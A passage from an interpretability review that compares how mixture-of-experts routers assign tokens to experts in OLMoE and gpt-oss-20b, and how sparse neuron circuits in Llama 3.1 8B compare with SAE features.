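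This result is weaker than it sounds, because OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, so nearly any expert the router selects will be in the top eight. As a control, Herbst and colleagues used sentences written for other experts, and the router left out the expert being tested in 80% of cases, compared with 87.5% for a randomly chosen expert. The experiment does show that labels help predict when the router selects an expert. It doesn't show what would happen without the expert, because Herbst and colleagues calculated the expert's contribution but did not remove the expert.

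The labels have the same weakness as the ratings of SoLU neurons, because Herbst and colleagues wrote and tested them using only the strongest examples. OLMoE's router sends an average expert one token in eight, or about 250,000 of the 2 million, and forty snippets of 32 tokens are a tiny and unusual part of that. A wrong label can also score highly. The label "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures" scored 0.88, but when Herbst and colleagues looked more closely, the expert seemed to respond to fragments of spelling. One of its strongest examples was the website name GuruFocus.com.

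### One expert with many unrelated features

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) observe that text contains far more fine-grained topics than any layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. Their superposed specialisation hypothesis holds that one expert handles a collection of unrelated topics. For example, they found an expert that responds to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices. If experts specialised in domains, related topics such as anatomy and diseases would be expected to share an expert.

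They give two reasons to expect unrelated topics to share an expert. First, unrelated topics rarely occur together, so they interfere less when they share an expert, just as rare features can share neurons. Second, load balancing may push related topics apart. If a training batch is mostly medical text, a balanced router has to spread that text over all the experts. This second reason applies only if batches are small, and OLMoE's batches of 4 million tokens probably covered many subjects.

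To test the hypothesis, Lasy and colleagues used SAEs to find which features make the router choose an expert. They measured an expert's margin, the amount by which its score exceeds the score required for selection. In gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that uses 4 of 32 experts, an expert with a score of 2.3 has a margin of 0.5 if the fourth-highest score among the others is 1.8. They used gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature adds to the margin. If removing a feature would lower this margin by 0.7, the expert would not have been selected without that feature.

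One study took the 20 most important features for each expert, had a language model describe them, and sorted all the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's features should fall into one cluster if the expert handles a single domain, and into about 16.6 if the features are random. The averages were 11.3 in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE. These experts therefore cover much more than a single topic, but their features are more closely related than chance would predict.

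Lasy and colleagues also compared how often each expert in gpt-oss-20b received text from 16 sources, such as GitHub and PubMed. A few experts had strong preferences, but most received text from each source at or below that source's overall rate. This is evidence against experts specializing in subjects that match these sources, but not against their specializing in grammar or other properties that occur in all of them.

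They then used the features to describe the experts. For 45 features per expert, Claude Sonnet 5 saw texts in which the feature was present and the router chose the expert, and texts in which the feature was present but the router didn't. It combined the patterns into one description. GPT-5.6 Luna used the description to classify 15 passages with tokens that went to the expert and 85 without. The table gives average F1 scores:

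| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's most common tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labelling method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

RouterInterp did about 65% better than token lists on gpt-oss-20b (an abstract of *RouterInterp* on the conference website gives 77%). This result supports the claim that descriptions need to list several patterns. But the descriptions still leave much of the routing unexplained. On gpt-oss-20b, just over half of the passages that the scorer matched to an expert contained no tokens routed to that expert.

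### Do the two accounts conflict?

Using the same labelling method, Herbst and colleagues got scores mostly above 0.8, while Lasy and colleagues got an average of only 0.31 on OLMoE. Their tests were very different, and always answering "yes" would score 0.67 in the first and 0.26 in the second. Herbst and colleagues used an expert's strongest examples, whereas Lasy and colleagues used any passage with a token that went to the expert, and also told the scorer to be stricter. The results can both be true if an expert performs a recognisable function when it contributes most and many other functions the rest of the time.

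If the role-playing expert, for example, receives anything like one token in eight, most of those tokens can't come from texts about role-playing games. Herbst and colleagues themselves observed that the router mostly sends it common words such as "and" and "of". Its label may describe its most distinctive contribution, but deleting the expert to remove knowledge of games could also affect how the model processes a lot of other text.

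The findings about neurons don't conflict with superposed specialisation either. An expert that receives both C code and recipes could have one neuron for "#include" and another for "basil". Each neuron would be easy to interpret even though the expert's tokens have little in common. Lasy and colleagues make the same distinction between an expert's weights and the router's decisions. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports neurons for particular domains inside experts that handle several domains. Even common words found in every domain activated different neurons in different domains.

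The disagreement is over whether an expert receives a coherent family of inputs, as Herbst and colleagues assume when they treat it as one module. Lasy and colleagues' evidence counts against this if "coherent" means "about one subject", but features about different subjects can call for the same operation. One OLMoE expert was active on the "i" of "i.e.", the "j" of "jungle", the "N" of "Nissen" and the drive letters in file paths. Its label covered only abbreviations and scored 0.46. These tokens share no subject, but the expert may have a single function, which is to continue text after a short fragment. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by meaning or by the processing they need.

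Other researchers have found experts that matter more for some subjects than for others. In *What Gets Activated* (2026), raising the weights of "domain experts" gave mathematics scores 1.2 to 5.5 points higher, depending on the model, than lowering them did. Lasy and colleagues reply that such results show an expert takes part in a task but don't show that it does nothing else.

### Sparse circuits from ordinary neurons

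Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features in a single dense model, Llama 3.1 8B, so differences in training can't explain their result. Their main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". They looked for the smallest set of neurons or features that could produce this difference.

Let m be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the incorrect one. To test a circuit, they replaced every neuron outside it with that neuron's average activation on such sentences, then calculated its faithfulness:

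faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m(nothing) is the preference when averages replace all the neurons. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 for nothing and 4.6 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. A second test replaces only the circuit's neurons with averages. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the same formula should then give a value close to 0. A representation is sparser if a smaller circuit does well on both tests.

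Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than SAE features partly because they used the MLP block's output, after W₂, which has no privileged basis. Using the hidden activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with a better method for choosing neurons, which replaces each nonlinearity with a linear function that gives the same output on the current text. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, although the model has more than 450,000 MLP neurons at every token.

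They also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method found 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

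None of this requires monosemantic neurons. Suppose a layer represents 1,000 features with 200 neurons and uses five neurons for each feature. A task that depends on one feature then has a circuit of only five neurons, even though each neuron helps represent 25 features on average. This overlap is hard to see in the test sentences because they all follow a few templates, and most of a neuron's other features never appear in them. In the Dallas example, one neuron that helped to produce "Austin" had the description "words ending in 'un'", which is unrelated to Texas.

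### A higher standard for redesigns

Arora and colleagues' result weakens one argument for changing the MLP block, which is that the neurons of ordinary models are useless for tracing a computation. They suggest that gated blocks and experts, which developers adopted for performance, may already have made activations sparser. A new expert design such as Monet or MoE-X therefore has to improve on ordinary MoE models as well as dense ones. In the chess tests, most of the new designs did not.

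Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and each circuit explains only one kind of text. A redesign could help if its neurons kept the same role across tasks. To test this, researchers could find circuits for many unrelated tasks in matched models with and without the redesign, then count how many tasks each neuron is involved in. The circuit results affect the case for bilinear layers less, because these layers are meant to show how features interact for every possible input, while a circuit of ordinary neurons describes only the inputs researchers have tried.
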